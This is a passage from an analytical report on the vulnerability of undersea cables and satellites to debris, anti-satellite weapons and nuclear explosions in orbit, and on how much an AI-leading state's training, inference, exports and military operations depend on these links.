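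The ten-year total ranged from 16 to 88, depending on how large a target the researchers assumed each satellite to be. The total also depends on the Sun, because solar activity makes the upper air denser, which increases drag. When they assumed the air stayed as thin as it is when the Sun is quiet, the total rose to 477. They chose that case to show how much drag matters, not as a forecast.

These totals exclude impacts by fragments smaller than 10 cm, many of which nobody can track. Jang and Linares (2024) found in *Simulating the Evolution of Lethal Non-Trackable Population* that models without such debris miss many collisions that disable working satellites. Service could therefore suffer sooner than the count of major collisions suggests.

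### What weapons tests have left in orbit

Destructive anti-satellite tests have produced 6,904 catalogued fragments, by Samson and Brett's count, and 2,773 of them are still in orbit. How long a fragment stays there depends mainly on its altitude, as tests by China and Russia show.

In a 2007 test, China destroyed a weather satellite more than 800 km up, where the air is so thin that debris can stay in orbit for decades. By 2009 the test had added over 2,000 fragments to the catalogue of tracked objects. In June 2025 its debris still made up a large part of the densest band of tracked fragments, at around 800 km.

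Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test hit a satellite at roughly 480 km. The test created 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, according to the U.S. Space Force. The debris endangered the crew of China's Tiangong station and the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians. Most of the fragments fell out of orbit within about two years.

Debris released at Starlink's altitude would threaten the most satellites but would clear fairly soon. Debris released much higher would last longer, but most of it would stay above the satellites an attacker wanted to hit. The risk of runaway debris also depends strongly on altitude. According to Lewis's figures, a constellation of one type of satellite Amazon uses could grow to about 40,000 satellites at 700 km before it caused runaway debris, while at 1,800 km a single satellite would be too many.

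Past tests did not stop anyone from using low orbit. The number of active satellites there grew by nearly 12,000 in the five years to July 2026, which include Russia's 2021 test. But a war could create far more debris than a test. If 100 missiles each produced as many trackable pieces as Russia's did, they would add 150,000, over 20 times the total from all tests so far. Smaller satellites would probably leave fewer pieces.

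Kessler listed anti-satellite warfare among the activities that might allow one failure to spread to many satellites on a timescale much shorter than years. The estimates of decades to centuries therefore apply better to accidents than to a long war with hundreds of deliberate break-ups. Even so, a state threatening to start a cascade could not promise when or whether the orbit would become unusable, though it would be much surer of the immediate damage from its missiles.

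### The suspected pellet weapon

Two intelligence services from NATO countries suspect Russia of developing a weapon to hit many satellites at once by releasing hundreds of thousands of tiny pellets into Starlink's orbits, the Associated Press reported in December 2025. Leicester (2025), in *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service*, saw the findings but could not verify them. The findings did not show whether Russia had tested the weapon or when it might be ready.

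Samson, who had not seen the findings, did not believe them. She said Russia had invested heavily in becoming a space power, and such a weapon would effectively cut it off from space too. She thought the work might be just an experiment by scientists hoping for funding. She also warned that people sometimes promote such alarming claims to justify spending on American weapons.

Brigadier General Christopher Horner, who commands the Canadian military's Space Division, was less dismissive. He had not been briefed on the weapon but called it "not implausible", given American allegations that Russia was also working on a nuclear one. He could not see how anyone would keep the pellets from hitting satellites other than Starlink's.

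Small objects can damage spacecraft. In November 2025 a suspected piece of debris damaged a Chinese spacecraft that was due to bring three astronauts home, and China had to launch an uncrewed replacement. Clayton Swope of CSIS expected pellets to mainly damage satellites' solar panels, which could put a satellite out of service. The pellets would then sink towards the two space stations, which orbit lower than Starlink.

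The pellets would be too small to track, which might make it harder to prove who had released them, though Swope thought people would work it out. He called the system a "weapon of fear" because Russia might be able to frighten its adversaries without ever using it. A vague press report could frighten them even if the weapon did not work, but such a report is poor evidence that Russia could disable a constellation this way.

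The weapon might also be illegal. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026), the legal scholar Louisa Handel-Mazzetti argues that a pellet cloud could count as a weapon of mass destruction because of the scale of its effects. But Article IV covers only weapons stationed in space. It would not cover a missile that released the pellets as soon as it reached space, although the general ban on the use of force would still apply.

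### How a nuclear explosion damages satellites

A nuclear explosion in space harms satellites with radiation, in two stages. It makes no blast wave because there is almost no air to carry one.

A nuclear explosion immediately releases X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which can damage any satellite that is close enough and not shielded by the Earth. In the simulation by Petersen and colleagues, X-rays immediately disabled 383 satellites, about 3 per cent of the 13,306 in the model. Other researchers, considering only this initial radiation, had earlier estimated that it would permanently disable no more than 5 per cent of non-military satellites.

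The larger losses come from electrons released by the explosion's radioactive debris as it decays. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons, which spiral back and forth along the field lines while drifting around the planet, forming an artificial radiation belt. Satellites pass through the belt repeatedly, and the damage to their electronics builds up.

In the simulation's central case, the belt and the initial burst together disabled 25 per cent of satellites within a day, 78 per cent within three days and 98 per cent within a week. The biggest uncertainty is how long the radioactive material stays above the atmosphere and supplies more electrons. The simulation covered a wide range of assumptions about this, and all of them led to the loss of over 99 per cent of ordinary satellites within a month.

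These results describe a severe case, because the researchers chose an explosion that would create an intense belt in crowded orbits. Other explosions of the same size produced belts less than a hundredth as strong, or no lasting belt at all. The researchers also gave every satellite in the model the same tolerance for radiation, although real designs vary.

High-altitude nuclear explosions have damaged satellites before. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) lists the 17 that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out between 1958 and 1962. The best known is Starfish Prime, which the United States set off high above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. It created a radiation belt that damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first, and Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test. Replacements launched after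 a modern attack could be damaged in the same way.

Estimates of how long the danger would last vary. Gombosi and colleagues write that the belts from the nuclear tests lasted weeks and months. *Radiation-Induced Dark Counts for Silicon Single-Photon Detectors in Space* (2021) estimates that a belt affecting low orbits lasts roughly 100 days. Some electrons from Starfish Prime, however, persisted for several years. These figures can all be right, because the belt weakens gradually and electrons last much longer in some parts of the magnetic field than in others. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjä rakentaa ydinasetta avaruuteen* reports that John Plumb, then a senior Pentagon official for space policy, told Congress that a large enough explosion could keep new satellites out of low orbit for up to a year.

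Even without the delay from radiation, replacing 10,000 Starlink satellites at SpaceX's 2025 launch rate would take more than three years. In the simulation, about 5,600 dead satellites would still be in low orbit a year after the explosion, and 2,100 after ten years. Most of the long-lasting ones would be at higher altitudes. At lower altitudes, a replacement could eventually face less risk of collision than if the explosion had never happened, because drag would have removed so many of the old satellites.

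### Would hardening save the satellites?

Engineers can harden a satellite against radiation with shielding and tougher electronics. Most commercial satellites have little of this protection. Petersen and colleagues repeated their simulation with satellites that could absorb three times as much radiation:

| Time after the explosion | Ordinary satellites disabled | Hardened satellites disabled |
|---|---|---|
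| 1 week | 98% | 72% |
| 15 days | 99.4% | 97% |
| 30 days | over 99% | over 99% |

After a large explosion, this degree of hardening would delay the loss of the constellation by only days, though those days might matter to a commander who needed satellites to coordinate a response. After a much smaller explosion, the same hardening reduced losses over a year from 92 per cent to 19 per cent, so a dominant power might find it worthwhile as protection against a weak attack.

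The averages also understate how long the toughest satellites might last. The researchers assumed that military satellites could absorb 30 to 50 times as much radiation as civilian ones, but they used a single average tolerance for the whole fleet. A satellite built to the military standard might last for weeks in conditions that would disable an ordinary one in two days. Hardening could keep a small group of military satellites working for a while, even if commercial networks failed.

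Shielding helps less against the initial burst, because gamma rays and neutrons pass through most of it. A satellite's best protection is to be far from the explosion or to have the Earth in between.

### Russia's nuclear anti-satellite programme

In February 2022 Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 into an unusual orbit at the upper edge of low Earth orbit. The Russian defence ministry said the satellite would test equipment under radiation and heavy charged particles. American officials came to suspect that it was linked to a nuclear weapon, but there is no public evidence that it carried one.

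*Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein 2026) explains that such a test could be useful because a nuclear weapon stationed in orbit might have to wait there for a long time, and its designers would want to know how the electronics coped with radiation. This explanation is consistent with Russia's own description of the satellite. Stein adds that the satellite appears to have failed. (The paper misprints the satellite's number as 2558.)

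The United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space, but it vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on doing so. In 2025 the American intelligence agencies included the programme in their annual threat assessment, which Verkkouutiset describes as effectively their first official acknowledgement of it.

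In its October 2026 assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, according to David's November article, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026). The agency thinks an explosion could be aimed at low, medium or geosynchronous orbits, according to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons*. Navigation and high-altitude communications satellites might therefore also be at risk, though Petersen and colleagues modelled only low orbits.

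Almost everything known about the programme comes from the American government, which has not published its evidence. It has made the same accusation under two presidents, and Russia has a plausible motive. Pentagon officials quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2024 saw the weapon as a way for Russia to compensate for its weakness in conventional forces. Stein found Russian military writers who regard Starlink as a legitimate target and worry that its owner could quickly restore it after a partial attack. A weapon that disabled the whole constellation would solve that problem. American plans for missile defences in orbit give Russia another reason to want such a weapon.

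Petersen and colleagues note that a missile could also deliver a nuclear weapon, so Russia would not have to keep one in space. The failure of a single test satellite is therefore little reassurance to a dominant power. Any state that has nuclear weapons and can launch them into space might be able to threaten low orbit, even if it has never built a weapon for that purpose.

### Who would be hurt?

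The United States would lose more satellites than anyone else in an attack on a whole orbit, because SpaceX owns most of those in low orbit. But about 5,000 have other owners, and debris or a radiation belt would damage the attacker's satellites too. Derek Tournear, then head of the Pentagon's Space Development Agency, called a nuclear explosion in space an attack on the world.

Countries that took no part in the conflict would lose communications, weather data and images of the ground. The explosion could also send an electromagnetic pulse to the surface, affecting an area as large as a continent. Petersen and colleagues did not model the damage on the ground but expect it to be severe. An attack on uncrewed satellites could therefore put hospitals and power grids at risk in uninvolved countries. Crews on both space stations would also be in danger.

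Some of the harm would outlast the satellites. Thousands of dead spacecraft would burn up over the following years, releasing metals into the upper atmosphere. Nobody yet knows how much this would affect its chemistry.

Russia has fewer satellites to lose than the United States or China, but it would struggle to replace them. It made only 17 launches in 2025, compared with an average of more than 26 a year between 1995 and 2015. Russian forces in Ukraine have also relied on images from a Chinese company, so destroying other countries' satellites would deprive Russia of services it cannot easily provide for itself. It might still accept these losses in a war against an opponent that depended on satellites much more than it did. The worst consequence for Russia could be damage to its relations with China.

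China would lose far more. It had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026, and over 510 of its satellites can gather intelligence, including on the movements of American aircraft carriers. It keeps a crew on Tiangong, is building two large constellations and aimed for 140 launches in 2026. Those launches would help it rebuild, but each new satellite gives it more to lose. China has much better reasons to jam or destroy selected satellites than to ruin an entire orbit.

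North Korea has very little in orbit, so it would lose almost nothing directly. It has nuclear weapons, and a 2019 American assessment noted that it could launch its own space rockets, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Security Report Examines Adversary Nations' Space Goals*. There is no public evidence that it is preparing a nuclear attack on satellites, and having a rocket and a bomb does not prove that it could combine them successfully. The main restraints on North Korea would be the possibility of American retaliation against its territory and the harm to China, which would be among the chief victims and which it depends on for most of its trade.

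If China became the AI-dominant power, the United States would have more to lose from a nuclear explosion in low orbit than any other weaker state. It could carry out such an attack more easily than North Korea could, but the explosion would destroy the largest American constellation along with China's. Unless China's fleet grew much larger than America's, the United States would do better to attack Chinese satellites individually.

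## How far does AI power depend on cables and satellites?

Destroying overseas cables or satellites would barely hinder the United States in building advanced AI models, because the largest data centres are on American soil and can exchange data over land. Selling AI abroad depends much more on cables, and using AI in a distant war depends heavily on satellites.

### The claim that cables limit AI

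Frazier argues that the resilience of the cable system limits how far the United States can pursue its AI ambitions. Large American cloud companies spent about $371 billion on data centres and computing in 2025. Frazier quotes a Meta executive as saying that data centres would be "really expensive warehouses" without the connections between them, which Frazier identifies as undersea cables.

Frazier also writes that the leading AI laboratories could not operate at the scale that global leadership requires if the cables were compromised. The footnote to this claim refers back to a passage about spare routes and repair ships, but that passage does not explain what the laboratories use cables for.

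Charles Mok argues in CircleID's *Undersea Cables as a Layer of the AI Tech Stack* (2026) that AI data centres cannot run in isolation. Companies divide the work of building a large model among many machines, which must keep exchanging results. They also spread users' requests over several data centres to share the load and guard against failures. Because about 99 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic goes by cable, Mok infers that the same is true of AI traffic. Mok concludes in a later article that the AI race "depends on undersea cable resilience".

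The 99 per cent figure applies only to AI traffic that crosses an ocean, and doesn't show how much of all AI traffic that is. The connection between data centres in Texas and Ohio, for example, runs over land. How much an AI-dominant power would lose if undersea cables were cut depends on what it uses AI for.

### Training

Training means building an AI model, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Training requires machines to exchange enormous amounts of data, so it would be very vulnerable to cable cuts if the machines were on different continents.

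Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. The research group Epoch AI tracks big sites using satellite images and building permits. The five with the most computing power are in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, and most of the sites on it are American. It probably misses many foreign sites, but one as large as Colossus 2, which draws over a gigawatt of power, would be hard to overlook. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* similarly reports that the United States has 15 of the 20 largest markets for the giant data centres that cloud companies use.

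Companies often build these sites in groups. Google's two main clusters, around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, top the ranking in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Three of the Omaha sites are about 15 miles (24 km) apart and a fourth is about 50 miles (80 km) away, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said Microsoft had signed contracts worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

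Engineers used to doubt that a single training run could span long distances. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich suggested the data centres involved would have to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. Nvidia has since tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates what a much larger training run would need. In its scenario, 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre on land, use a total of 10 gigawatts of power to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves.

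Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It calculates how the parameters should change, then exchanges the result with the other sites. The sites combine their results and make the same update before starting the next batch. Computing each batch takes about 4.8 seconds, and the run needs about 1.8 million updates in 100 days. Each exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second to avoid lengthening the run by more than 5 per cent.

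A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so distance alone is not a problem. Capacity is a bigger one, because each link must carry 6,000 Tbps in both directions. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and 12 times that of a modern 500 Tbps cable. This is affordable on land, where Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

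The same run would be awkward to split across an ocean. If a single 500 Tbps cable joined two parts of the network, each exchange would take over two seconds. That could make the run take almost 50% longer, unless the machines could do useful work while they waited.

Newer training methods need much less capacity. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes experiments in which sites worked alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, or sent compressed results while they kept computing. These methods cut the required capacity by a factor of 100 to 500, which would bring 6,000 Tbps down to between 12 and 60 Tbps, an amount one ocean cable could carry. They also make training less efficient. In one set of experiments, using eight groups of machines instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

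A dominant power that ran short of electricity at home could use such methods to train models on several continents, which would make it more dependent on cables than it is now. But the methods would also make a cable cut less disruptive, because each site would have its own copy of the model and could work alone for longer.

Google may already be moving toward training AI models across continents. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026* (2026) that the company could now spread training over multiple sites and more than a million chips "globally". He did not say whether any training run had crossed an ocean.

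Training also needs data, some of it from abroad, but text takes up little space. Epoch AI's hypothetical training run uses 2,000 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At 4 bytes per token, a 500 Tbps cable could carry all of them in about two minutes. Companies can also collect most of their data long before a crisis.

### Inference

A user's request and the model's reply also consist of tokens, so the number of tokens gives a rough idea of the traffic. For a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens a month, the calculation is:

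1,000 trillion tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 12 billion bits per second

That is 12 gigabits per second (Gbps), and 1,000 Gbps make one Tbps. Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to Pichai. ByteDance's Doubao models were handling 180 trillion a day by June, as 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) reports. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a total for all of China. The table assumes that months have 30 days and that every token travels over a cable.

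| | Tokens a month | Average traffic | Share of one 500 Tbps cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.2 quadrillion | 40 Gbps | 0.008% |
| Doubao | 5.4 quadrillion | 67 Gbps | 0.013% |
| All of China | 15 quadrillion | 185 Gbps | 0.037% |

Google's models processed 19 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in May and, according to ETV Bharat (2026), 32 billion by late October. Even if all of Google's token traffic grew at that pace, it would take over seven years to fill one cable.

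The calculation overstates the traffic in some ways. Many requests come from users in the same country as the data centre. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out that such totals mainly measure computing effort. A model may produce pages of reasoning that the user never sees, and those tokens need not leave the data centre.

But the calculation also leaves a lot out:

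- **Images.** Google handles over 50 billion visual searches a month, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. If each involved a picture of 1 megabyte, they would add about 154 Gbps, nearly four times as much as the text.
- **Video.** A live stream of reasonable quality needs about 5 million bits per second. A million simultaneous streams would use 1 per cent of a 500 Tbps cable, and 100 million would fill it.
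- **Agents.** An AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, may copy whole databases while producing few tokens. If 100 million agents each moved a gigabyte a day across an ocean, they would need about 9 Tbps.
- **Repeated context.** Some applications send the whole conversation again with every new message. A provider that stores earlier text for reuse might leave the repeats out of its count, even though they crossed the cable.
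- **Packaging and peaks.** Replies often arrive a few words at a time, and each piece carries addressing information that can be larger than the words. Traffic in the busiest hour is also well above the average.

Even if these omissions mean that Google's real traffic is 100 times the estimate for text, that traffic would need only 4 Tbps, less than 1 per cent of one cable's capacity. A dominant power with a few working cables could keep its most valuable AI services running abroad by giving them priority over entertainment. Only very heavy video use would change that conclusion.

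Slower routes would not matter much either, because rerouting typically adds tens of milliseconds, while a model may take several seconds to answer a difficult question. Delay matters more for spoken conversation and for controlling machines remotely. An agent could also have trouble if the customer's systems it worked with had lost their own connections.

### Customers and data centres abroad

American AI companies have far more users abroad than at home. The AI summaries in Google's search results reach over 2.5 billion people a month, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The United States has about 340 million people, so more than four-fifths of those users must live elsewhere. Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) names corporate customers including the British bank HSBC, the Swiss drug company Roche and the South Korean internet company Kakao. It also names Bell Canada,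 which Google can reach over land.

A short interruption would cost these companies significant revenue but do little harm to the country. Google's cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Free Press Journal. If half of that came from overseas and a cable attack stopped that half for a month, Google would lose about $5 billion, or less than 0.02 per cent of annual American income.

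A lasting loss of foreign income would be more serious than a brief one, because AI companies need income to pay for more computing. Google expected to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, about six times as much as in 2022. If foreign customers became permanently harder to reach, companies might build less.

Putting data centres near customers is one way to protect foreign sales. Once a company has copied a model to a site abroad, the site can answer local requests without contacting the company's home country. Updating the model takes little network capacity. A model with 72 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take about 32 hours to send over a 10 Gbps connection. Some smaller models don't need a data centre. Users have downloaded Google's Gemma models, which can run on local devices, over 900 million times.

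A foreign site may still rely on systems at home to check accounts, collect payment or watch for misuse, though its owner could move those functions abroad too. Security is a harder problem, because an AI-dominant power might not want to leave copies of its best models in a country it could lose contact with. If it kept those models at home, its foreign customers would need a cable to use them.

The Persian Gulf illustrates how geography affects this risk. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced plans for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi. The site could reach customers in neighbouring countries over land, but its traffic to India would normally go through undersea cables, and much of its traffic to Europe would pass through the Red Sea. Rashid writes that the cable cuts there in 2025 disrupted cloud and financial traffic between London and Dubai.

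Rashid, whose company sells the land route through Iraq, also estimates that the Red Sea carries about 17 per cent of global internet traffic, far more than the 6.5 per cent in Porcellacchia and colleagues' model. The land route is 4,500 km long and already carries data between the Gulf and Europe. Other companies are building or planning routes across Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Israel.

Without the sea cables, a Gulf data centre could therefore still serve its own region and perhaps part of Europe, but it would be cut off from many customers in Asia and harder for its American owners to use. One such site is a small part of American computing. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, have 15.7 gigawatts in total. If American companies moved a large share of their computing to the Gulf or to Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists two sites, cable cuts could deprive the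 United States of computing power as well as sales.

### Military use

Frazier lists military logistics and intelligence analysis among the AI uses that are becoming more sensitive to slow or broken connections. For armed forces, losing satellites would usually be worse than losing cables, because ships, aircraft and troops on the move cannot plug into a cable.

Satellite images help a commander find targets. AI makes the images more valuable, since software can search thousands of them for a missile launcher while a human analyst studies a few. But the images must be recent, because a mobile launcher can drive away within an hour and software can't work out its new position from yesterday's image. Aircraft and drones can also take pictures, though they have to fly much closer to the enemy.

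Without navigation signals, a missile can still estimate its position from its own movements, but small errors build up over a long flight. It can also compare images from its camera with a stored map. AI can make this matching more reliable, though it remains difficult over open sea or through cloud. The map may come from older satellite images.

Communications satellites connect distant forces to their commanders. The operator of a remotely controlled drone needs to receive its video and send it instructions. The horizon or terrain can block direct radio, so long-range drones often use satellites. A weapon designed around such a link may be useless without it, as Ukraine's air defence units found when SpaceX slowed their Starlink service.

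AI running on the weapon reduces this dependence. A drone that can recognise a target and steer towards it does not need an operator for the last part of its flight, which is often where jamming is worst. It can also send much less data. A minute of video at 5 million bits per second is 37.5 megabytes, whereas a text message giving a target's type and position might be 200 bytes. A short message is easier to get past a jammer, and the drone can store it and resend it later.

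A small drone has little room for chips and batteries, so it cannot run the largest AI models on board. Once out of contact, it cannot receive news that the target has moved, that civilians have arrived or that the war has ended. A government that wants a person to approve each attack also needs a working link when that person decides. On-board AI can therefore replace a continuous video link well, but it is a poor substitute for the satellites that find targets and carry new orders.

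A dominant power depends much more on satellites and undersea cables when it fights far from home. Near its own territory, it can use land cables, aircraft, ordinary radio and ground-based radar. The United States usually fights on other continents, where it has few of these. A weaker state that disabled satellites over its own region could therefore blunt an American attack without affecting AI research in Texas.

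### If China leads

China's AI development would be at least as hard to disrupt from the sea as America's. Two of its well-known AI sites, Alibaba's at Zhangbei and Huawei's at Horinger, are inland in the north. They are small by American standards. Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 66,000 H100 chips in September 2025, according to Epoch AI, less than a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has now. A China that had overtaken the United States would need far more computing power, but could build it at home and connect it over land.

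China also has a huge domestic market, judging by TechNode's report of 500 trillion tokens a day. Companies that earned most of their income there would lose less from a cable attack than American companies that depended on income from abroad.

Chinese AI services overseas would be more exposed. Mok notes in CircleID that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had not invested in undersea cables, leaving them to state-owned telephone companies that compete poorly abroad. Since 2020 the United States has blocked American companies from building new cables to Hong Kong. Mok also reports that new cables across the Pacific increasingly avoid the South China Sea and run through Guam, the Philippines and Indonesia. American rules adopted in August 2025 also restrict Chinese-controlled companies' ability to obtain licences for cables that land in the United States or lease capacity on them.

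If China led in AI, the United States might be able to obstruct Chinese AI exports by law, without damaging a cable. It would have less power over China's sales to Russia and Central Asia, which China can reach over land.

China's military dependence on satellites would vary with its ambitions. In a war over Taiwan, many of its forces could use communications based on the mainland, but they would still want satellites to find American ships far out in the Pacific. If China began to fight on other continents, it would need satellites as much as the United States does today.

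### A year without overseas links

If an attack cut every undersea cable to the United States and repairs took a year, American laboratories could still train models, and American companies, government agencies and households could still use them. AI would continue to speed up research and weapons design inside the country, although laboratories would have trouble working with colleagues overseas.

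Foreign sales would shrink to what data centres abroad, satellites and any surviving cables from Canada and Mexico could support. The lost income might slow the construction of new data centres, so Frazier's ceiling could take effect after a year or more, but it would not do so in the first weeks, when a weaker state would be hoping for concessions.

If the United States also lost most of its satellites, its forces overseas would still have AI on their ships, aircraft and drones, but would find it much harder to locate distant targets and change plans during an operation. Attacking cables and satellites would do almost nothing to help a weaker state stop an AI-dominant power from building a more capable model. The weaker state would have a better chance of keeping that power's forces away from its borders.

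## Could an AI-dominant power make the links redundant?

An AI-dominant power could easily afford enough spare cables, repair ships and satellites to withstand most attacks on its links. Ten extra Atlantic cables at about $250 million each would cost less than 1 per cent of what large American cloud companies spent on data centres and computing in 2025. The obstacle is time, because a long cable or a repair ship ordered today would not be ready until about 2030, and AI can do little to speed up shipyards or foreign governments' permits.

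### More cables on separate routes

The largest planned cable is Meta's Project Waterworth, announced in February 2025. It will run more than 50,000 km and land in the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and Australia. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta says it plans to build the world's longest undersea internet cable* (2025) reports that Meta expects to finish towards the end of the decade but has given no exact year or cost. TelecomTV's *Meta unveils plan for world’s longest subsea cable* cites industry veteran Sunil Tagare's estimate that it will cost about $2 billion at first and $5 billion to $10 billion over five to ten years.

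The route of Meta's cable avoids the Red Sea and the South China Sea. Silicon UK's *Meta To Build World's Longest Subsea Fibre Cable* reports that Meta will lay parts of the cable as deep as 7,000 metres and use stronger burial methods in risky shallow water. That would put much of it beyond the reach of anchors, though perhaps not of specialised submarines. The cable will not land in Europe, so it would be little help if an attack cut the cables between New York and London.

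Meta's previous giant cable, the 45,000 km 2Africa, took about five years. A group of companies launched the project in 2020 and completed the main part in November 2025. Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025) says the work spanned 50 jurisdictions. Shorter cables are not much quicker. Synapse, a 9,700 km cable between Brazil and the United States announced in January 2026, should be ready in 2029 or 2030, according to S&P Global (2026).

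A new cable may improve security less than it increases capacity if it lands near older ones. Synapse's American end will be at Tuckerton, New Jersey, in the East Coast corridor that already carries a fifth of the world's traffic, so an attack on that corridor could cut Synapse along with the older cables.

Some planned routes are much more separate. Porcellacchia and colleagues list Blue-Raman, which will connect Europe to India without crossing Egypt, and Far North Fiber, which will connect Europe to Japan through the Arctic. The European Commission is supporting two more Arctic routes to Asia, at an estimated cost of €4.3 billion in public and private money. But cables in the far north can take a long time to repair. When a cable serving Nome, Alaska, broke in January 2025, the weather kept repair crews away for several months.

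A rival can also delay a cable without damaging anything. China withheld permits for work in waters it claims in the South China Sea, which set back a cable between Singapore and Japan by several years. Companies can route cables around such waters, as the builders of Echo and Bifrost did, but the longer route costs more.

### More repair ships

The repair fleet is ageing while the network grows. TeleGeography's *It’s Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships* (2025) projects that total cable length will rise by 48 per cent by 2040. By then about two-thirds of today's maintenance ships will have reached the end of their service lives.

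The $3 billion would buy 20 ships at about $150 million each, but 15 would replace old ships and only five would add to the fleet. Sea Technology's *Market Forecast* reports that owners will need 13 of the replacements between 2026 and 2035. Even with the five extra ships, spending the whole sum would only preserve the present level of service, in which repairs take more than 50 days on average to begin.

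A dominant power that wanted to recover quickly from an attack would have to buy repair ships. Suppose again that an attack severs 15 cables in one corridor and each repair takes ten days. Three ships would need 50 days, while eight would need 20. The five extra ships would cost about $750 million, a small sum for a large navy. They would also need crews, spare cable and, in a war, escorts.

New repair ships would not arrive soon. The British company Global Marine ordered one from a Sri Lankan yard in July 2026 and expects it in the last quarter of 2029, according to *Global Marine Orders Cable Maintenance Vessel* (Annals, 2026). A government in a hurry could buy and convert existing ships if it could find suitable ones.

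Several governments are considering help for the industry. TeleGeography's *The Regulatory and Geopolitical Environment of Cable Faults and Maintenance* mentions plans for an Indian-owned ship, subsidies in Japan, and joint public and private funding in the European Union. Most of the new ships will be needed in Asia, so a fleet built around commercial demand might leave the Atlantic with too few.

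### Watching the seabed

Surveillance is the quickest of these defences to expand, because much of it uses existing ships, cables and data. In January 2025 the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, activated a tracking system called Nordic Warden. It combines ships' broadcast positions with other data and uses AI to assess the risk from each vessel that enters one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel and the Baltic. If a ship looks suspicious, the system tracks it and warns the group's members and NATO.

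Software of this kind could reduce the number of vessels that officials have to check. Windward counted 13,079 drifting vessels in the North Sea in 2025. If the software could safely dismiss 90 per cent of them, officials would still have about 25 a week to check. If it could dismiss 99 per cent, they would have two or three a week, few enough to question by radio or inspect from an aircraft.

A cable can also act as a sensor. An instrument on shore sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the light that scatters back. A nearby ship or a dragging anchor shakes the fibre and changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows how far away the disturbance is. The method works best fairly close to land, where anchors do most of their damage.

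A warning is useful only if someone can act on it in time, and a patrol ship might be a day away from a cable in the open Atlantic. An attacking ship's crew can also switch off its position signal or send a false one, and a submarine sends none. AI-aided tracking is therefore a good defence against a few merchant ships in busy coastal waters but a much weaker one against a navy.

### How much satellites could carry

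Porcellacchia and colleagues took their figure of 350 Tbps for Starlink's capacity from the company's report for 2024, and capacity has grown considerably since. Starlink's *Progress 2025* says that SpaceX added more than 270 Tbps in 2025 with over 3,000 satellites, or about 0.09 Tbps each. That brings the total launched to about 620 Tbps.

SpaceX launched about 2,200 more satellites between January and mid-November 2026, which would add roughly 200 Tbps if each had the same capacity. Its new V3 satellites have far more capacity, at 1 Tbps each. The first 26 to enter service went up on 28 September, and another 26 followed on 13 November, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. These launches would bring the total to about 870 Tbps, minus the capacity of old satellites that have since burned up.

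| Link | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|
| One new undersea cable | 500 Tbps or more |
| All of Starlink, 2024 | 350 Tbps |
| All of Starlink, end of 2025 | 620 Tbps |
| All of Starlink, November 2026 | up to 870 Tbps |
| Taiwan's undersea cables | 83 Tbps |
| Starlink satellites able to serve Taiwan at one moment | a few hundred Gbps |

The whole constellation can now carry more data than one new cable, but no single place can use all that capacity, because most satellites are over oceans or other countries at any moment. Taiwan covers about 0.007 per cent of the Earth's surface. If 11,100 satellites were spread evenly, fewer than one would be directly above the island on average. Terminals can also connect to satellites that are not directly overhead, so a handful are within reach. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that these could supply a few hundred Gbps, well under 1 per cent of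 the capacity of Taiwan's cables.

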